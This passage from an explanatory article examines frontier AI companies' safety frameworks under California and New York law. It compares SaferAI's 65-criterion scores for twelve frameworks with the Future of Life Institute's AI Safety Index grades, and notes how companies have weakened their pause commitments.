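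A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a business the size of OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law doesn't require an independent audit, though a framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors. Outsiders may find it hard to spot a violation because, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

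New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, but they will set the thresholds themselves. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to be vague, because a more precise promise is easier to break. A company could be fined for breaking the promise "We will stop training if the model solves 20% of these tasks", but almost certainly not for breaking "We may consider pausing as appropriate".

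Companies can also put their stricter promises in a separate document from the one they use to comply with the law. OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as going beyond legal requirements in places. It is therefore unclear whether breaking that promise would break California law. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. There are innocent reasons to separate the documents, since a legal document has to use the law's definitions and a company may want to experiment elsewhere. But the legal document is the best place to start for anyone who wants to know what a company must do, and not just what it intends to do.

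### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The effect of a law like California's depends on what the frameworks commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, published an assessment of twelve frameworks in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for dealing with it perfectly. A score of 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

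The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, and risk analysis covers its risk tolerance, KRIs and KCIs. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
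| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
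| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of every framework combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row shows an imaginary company that copied the best answer to each criterion from any of the frameworks. Its score of 54% is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already have. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best answer came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these other companies. They also point out that a company can make ambitious promises more easily if it is unlikely to have to keep them soon.

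### Clear procedures, vague thresholds

The frameworks did much better on the procedure for making a go/no-go decision than on the information that goes into it.

| Part of the decision | Scores |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all others below 10% |
| KRI thresholds in words | Highest 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) |
| KRI thresholds in numbers | Eight of twelve at 10% or below |
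| KCI thresholds in numbers, for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Reasons why the safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | Highest 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Go/no-go procedure | Ten of twelve at 50% or more, six of them at 75% |
| Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | Highest 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) |

A framework can score well on procedure by explaining who decides, when and on what basis, even if its threshold is vague. For example, the chief executive might decide on each release after an advisory group reports whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help with weapons. Staff would know who writes the report and who reads it, but not what result would lead to a "no".

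Procedures are also easier to write. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and approval steps for decades, and an AI company can copy them, but nobody has an established way to convert a test score into a probability of catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low governance scores may be an adoption problem, because good practices exist and companies don't use them, while the low risk analysis scores may be an innovation problem, because good methods still need to be developed.

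That explanation fits the commitment to halt less well, because a company can write a firm halt clause without any new science. It does have to give up some of its freedom while competitors keep theirs, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. The clauses lost marks for different reasons. OpenAI's didn't cover withdrawing a released model, Meta's applied only to models that "uniquely enable" a harm, and xAI's made shutting a system down optional by using the word "may". A company can also score much higher on this commitment than on its go/no-go procedure, as xAI did with 50% and 10%.

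The percentages aren't strictly comparable across criteria, because a framework might get 75% on an easy checklist and 50% on a demanding one. Still, the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures, since most of the frameworks explain how the company makes decisions, but hardly any contain a number that would determine a decision.

Even in governance, a clear go/no-go procedure did not guarantee independent checks. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon each scored 75% for the procedure but 0% for internal audit. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and all twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

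The EU code addresses several of these gaps. It limits delays to outside findings, offers a model of a separate risk executive, and requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, no company's framework scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk. The signatories may still be complying with the code, because the assessment used public frameworks and the AI Office may have received something more detailed.

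### How far to trust the scores

The study scores companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company that ignored an impressive framework would score well, and one with careful staff but a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

They also scored whether a framework contains a practice, without judging the practice's quality. A company can get credit for a clearly defined capability threshold that is far too high to prevent harm. A high score therefore shows that a framework covers the right subjects, not that the company's models are safe.

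The scores also depend on the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from the risk management scheme by Campos and colleagues. Three of the six people who wrote the assessment had also worked on that scheme. A company could lose marks for taking a different but equally sound approach. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42's marks seem generous. But G42 probably had an advantage, since its advisers and examiners shared a view of what a good framework contains.

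Small differences in the ranking mean little. Anthropic is one point ahead of OpenAI because of its governance score. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Meta is also one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and without governance they would tie at 23%. Google DeepMind lost governance marks partly because version 3.0 of its framework replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

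Several of the scores are for documents no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still included a promise to pause training. Its 50% score for halting would almost certainly be lower under the current policy, while its score for risk identification or monitoring could be higher or lower. Meta and Google DeepMind have also published new versions, but in November 2026 OpenAI was still using the version assessed in the study.

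According to the revised study, Anthropic at least explained at length why it had changed its policy. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of theirs without a clear explanation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. The EU code now requires signatories to record how and why they change a framework.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on a much wider range of behaviour. Seven outside experts assessed them on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, research papers and companies' answers to a survey. Only four indicators are about safety frameworks. Others cover the harms models already cause, what companies disclose, and how they prepare for losing control of AI.

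Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |

Both assessments rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. They rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently, mostly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for explaining how its models could lead to catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release. They marked Google DeepMind down for wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also gives credit for what a company does outside its framework. For risk assessment, for example, it gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

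Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta even in the index's grades for safety frameworks, so the index's wider scope can't fully explain the difference. Both companies had published new frameworks by July, and the expert panel may have judged them differently than a detailed checklist would. The gap between a C and a C- is small, and so is the one-point gap in the other direction.

The index may have its own biases. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its panel includes the founder of Encode, the advocacy group whose Nathan Calvin questioned OpenAI's rating of its models in July. A panel with different views might have given higher grades. But the grades would have to be much higher to change the overall result, since no company got an overall grade above C+, and the highest grade for preparing for existential risks was a D+.

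The panel was especially critical of promises to pause, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to stop on their own when a model came close to certain limits. One comment called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had started to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

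The EU code is the closest replacement because it forbids signatories to proceed when a risk is unacceptable and gives a regulator the evidence behind each decision. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute didn't have that evidence, so they couldn't check whether a particular "go" was justified. The AI Office can try to check, if it has enough skilled people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff when they finished the chapter in July 2025. They had written the rules for about five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's compute threshold within a few years.
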